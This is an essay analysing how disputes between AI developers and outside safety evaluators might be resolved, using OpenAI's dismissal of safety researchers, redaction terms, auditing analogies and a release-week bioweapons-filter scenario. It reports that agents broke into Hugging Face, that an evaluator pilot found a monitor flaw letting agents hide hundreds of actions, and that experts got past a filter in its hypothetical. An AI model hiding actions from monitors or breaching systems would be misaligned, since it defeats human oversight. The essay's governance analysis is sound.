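In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI suspected the three safety researchers it fired of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with the outside researcher. OpenAI said its investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and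 denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company added that the breach went beyond what the three had described in their public letter.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he said that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*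 reports that all three denied being behind the leak.

Both accounts could be true, since someone whose job was to talk to evaluators could also have told them something the company had forbidden. OpenAI has not published its evidence, the disappearing messages may no longer exist, and no court, regulator or outside investigator is known to have made a finding.

The dismissals could affect evaluations whichever side is right. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening. An evaluator would struggle to measure this, because frightened employees may still attend their interviews but say less.

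Clear instructions to staff about what they can share would help. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architecture. Under that rule, employees know which subjects are off limits and can defend having discussed anything else.

### Protection for employees and evaluators

OpenAI promises to protect employees from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith through its own channels. But the company is the first to interpret that promise, and it may also be the party accused of retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommended clear legal protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators.

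California adopted part of this in 2025 with SB 53, which protects certain safety employees of frontier developers who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to rely on some other law or on company policy for protection. Legislators could extend the law to reports made to designated evaluators, with an exception for information the evaluator did not need to know.

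Safe harbours protect the evaluator instead. Brundage and colleagues would make this protection conditional on following established good practice, but that condition is hard to apply while evaluators still disagree about what good practice is. A developer could argue in court that an unusual test did not meet this condition, even though unusual tests sometimes reveal new dangers.

### Disagreements about method and meaning

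Publishing a disagreement can make an evaluation more useful. In a 2025 report, Anthropic judged that the risk of its model Claude Opus 4 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and accepted the conclusion, but disputed some of the arguments and evidence behind it. Anthropic published the criticism, so readers could see which parts of the reasoning METR found weak.

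It was also an easy case, because the two organisations agreed on the level of risk. Anthropic had already released the model, so if METR had called the risk high, Anthropic would have had to choose between withdrawing it and openly overruling its reviewer.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication, without letting them influence the conclusions. This works if the evaluator has misread a log or tested the wrong version of a model. It is harder when a developer says that a test overstated the danger because real attackers would have less skill. This objection is partly factual and partly a judgement, so the evaluator could reasonably print it next to the finding instead of changing the finding.

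An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, which lists the models Apollo has tested for deception, records that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Readers learn much more from a refusal if they know the reason, because the evaluator may have run out of time with the model or may have distrusted the results.

### Delays and redactions

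From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to give the public only a broad summary.

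OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. These terms were stricter than the standard practice OpenAI had described to Reuters. OpenAI also told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified this, so the public had no independent confirmation of it.

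A developer has a good reason to delay publication, since a detailed description of an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants evaluators to allow time for fixes before they publish. Software security has a similar custom, but with a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a developer could delay publication for as long as it left the flaw unfixed.

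Apollo's terms with OpenAI are better than those of the summer pilot. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom because, according to thezvi, it will not be able to publish results about internal-only models. Such results could be very important, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's systems.

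A developer could prevent some disputes over publication by committing to terms before anyone knows the results. A questionnaire for AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) lists one such commitment, in which the company promises to reproduce an independently written report, without redactions, in the document that accompanies a new model. The evaluator would still have to leave out dangerous information, but it, not the company, would decide what to omit.

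### What auditors, brokers and builders do

Financial auditors have a standard way of recording disagreement. An auditor that accepts a company's accounts gives an unqualified opinion. If it accepts them except for one significant item, such as the value of a warehouse, it gives a qualified opinion and explains the exception. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole are misleading, and a disclaimer means that the auditor could not gather enough evidence to judge. The SEC generally won't accept a public company's accounts with a qualified opinion, so managers have a strong reason to settle any disagreement before the auditor issues its opinion.

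AI evaluators have begun to do something similar. Apollo promises to describe the questions it could not assess, and Kalkar and colleagues want every finding to list what the evaluator excluded and how this limits the conclusion. But AI evaluators have no agreed set of opinions, so one may write "some concerns" where another would write "inadequate". And no authority automatically rejects a model whose evaluator has given the equivalent of a qualified opinion.

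Public companies in the United States must also announce a change of auditor within four business days. They must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any significant disagreements from roughly the previous two years, including resolved ones. They must also ask the former auditor to state in a letter whether it agrees with this account, and they must file that letter publicly. Most companies report no disagreement, and the letter is valuable because it shows whether the former auditor accepts that.

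None of the reported AI agreements requires a developer to give a reason for dropping an evaluator. Such a requirement would be easy to add and would need no new law. If a developer dropped an evaluator after a bad report, the evaluator could then contradict the stated reason in a letter, though the confidentiality clause would have to allow such a letter.

Brokerage firms can appeal when FINRA disciplines them. The case goes from a hearing panel to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC and then to a federal appeals court. The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty but not increase it. Most penalties don't take effect until the SEC has decided, but a bar or an expulsion normally takes effect at once. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

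A jointly owned AI body would also have to decide whether its orders take effect while an appeal is pending. If an order to delay a launch by five weeks had no effect until the appeal was over, the developer could launch on schedule. If the order took effect immediately, a developer that won its appeal would already have lost the five weeks. The planned Standards Authority has no supervisor to hear an appeal.

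Companies sometimes settle technical questions quickly through expert determination, in which they agree in advance to accept a neutral specialist's decision. For example, an independent accountant may settle the final price when one company buys another. Courts seldom reopen the decision unless the expert acted dishonestly or answered the wrong question. Under British construction law, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must comply with the decision, even if they later take the dispute to court.

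OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on oversight and dispute resolution, but none of the reported terms gives a neutral expert the final decision. According to Kalkar and colleagues, bodies that could adjudicate disputes about AI evaluation are nascent. Many qualified experts work for developers or rival evaluators, so neutral ones would be hard to find quickly, and the parties would need to choose and vet a panel before any dispute began. Even then, the panel could decide whether a test had followed its plan, but not how much risk the public should bear.

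Charnock and colleagues suggest escalating disputes in stages. A senior employee responsible for safety would deal with the evaluator's findings first. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As embedded assessments matured, the worst unresolved cases would go to a government body. A board is less likely than a product manager to care about one launch date, but its directors are not neutral because they have duties to the company.

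### One week before a release

Suppose an evaluator tells a developer, a week before the planned release of a model, that the model's filter against requests about biological weapons is inadequate. Experts got past the filter in 12 of 200 attempts. The developer replies that the testers knew far more biology than a likely attacker and spent up to six hours on each attempt. Repeating the test with less expert testers would take five weeks.

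A contracted auditor can't stop the release. It can ask the developer's managers to wait and then, if its agreement allows, appeal to the board. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the board's Safety and Security Committee, together with the full board, can delay a release until the company has addressed safety concerns. If the release is a week away, the evaluator has time to appeal only if it can contact the directors itself. If the board sides with the managers, the evaluator can publish its objection. But if its agreement gives the developer 30 days to fix problems first, customers will use the model for more than three weeks before they hear about the dispute.

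A jointly owned body could delay the release if its members had agreed to obey it. Directors from rival companies might favor a delay because their own companies could sell more during it, but they might also prefer a lenient precedent because their next models would face the same test. They would also learn about a rival's weakness and its launch date, which could raise antitrust problems. The body could avoid much of this by giving the decision to a standing panel of outsiders and telling the other members only the result.

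A public authority could order a temporary hold on a release if a law gave it that power. The freeze on Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows how quickly officials can act and why developers want a procedure for lifting a hold. The law could let the authority hold a release for five weeks, the time needed for the new test, and let the developer ask a court to review the order within days.

| | Contracted auditor | Jointly owned body | Public authority |
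|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the dispute before the release date | The developer's managers, and the board if the evaluator can contact it | The body's staff or panel, and perhaps rival companies | Officials, and the public if the authority publishes its order |
| What the developer risks | Lawsuits and lost trust if it goes ahead and the evaluator was right | Losing sales or secrets to its rivals | Losing five weeks of sales even if the evaluator was wrong |
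| What the evaluator risks | Its next contract or its access, and its credibility if the alarm proves false | A smaller budget, or an accusation that it favours a rival | Pressure from politicians, and defeat in court |

In all three cases the two sides could look for a compromise between full release and delay. The developer could release the model on time but only to customers it had vetted, or block all detailed questions about dangerous viruses until the second test was finished. Blocking the questions would annoy some legitimate biologists for five weeks, but the developer could keep its launch date, and the evaluator would not have to prove its case by Tuesday.

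### Who should have to prove the case

If no compromise is possible and the evidence is inconclusive, most current AI agreements let the developer release the model unless someone persuades its leaders not to. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on the evaluator.

In American law, the burden of proof depends on the product. A company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under a 1994 law, the agency must prove that a dietary supplement is unsafe before banning it. In 1997 the agency proposed restrictions on ephedra, a herbal stimulant linked to heart attacks and strokes, but it did not ban ephedra supplements until 2004.

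Whether to delay depends on how much each mistake would cost. Suppose the five-week delay would cost the developer and its customers $20 million. Suppose also that an inadequate filter would have a 10% chance of being exploited during those weeks, causing $2 billion of harm. The expected loss from an inadequate filter would then be $200 million, so delay is worthwhile if the evaluator has more than a 10% chance of being right. If the filter guarded against a fraud that could cause only $100 million of harm, the expected loss would be $10 million, and delay would not be worthwhile even if the evaluator were certainly right.

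Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the example shows why siding with whoever is more likely to be right can lead to a bad decision. An evaluator that is probably wrong may still have a good case for delay when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible. For smaller harms that a developer can correct after release, it makes more sense to require the evaluator to prove its objection.

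Developers can fairly reply that nobody can prove a model safe. An evaluator that only had to express doubt could block every release. If its alarms were right only one time in twenty, each delay in the example would cost $20 million and prevent $10 million of harm on average. So the evaluator should first have to identify a specific danger and present evidence that another expert could examine. The developer would then have to show that the safeguard was adequate, or wait until the agreed test was over.

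The developer is also better placed than the evaluator to produce the missing evidence, because it holds the logs, controls access to the model and chooses the launch date. If releases go ahead when the evidence is inconclusive, the developer gains by giving evaluators little time and few documents. Delaying release in such cases would instead give the developer a reason to hand over the model early enough that a second test could settle the disagreement.
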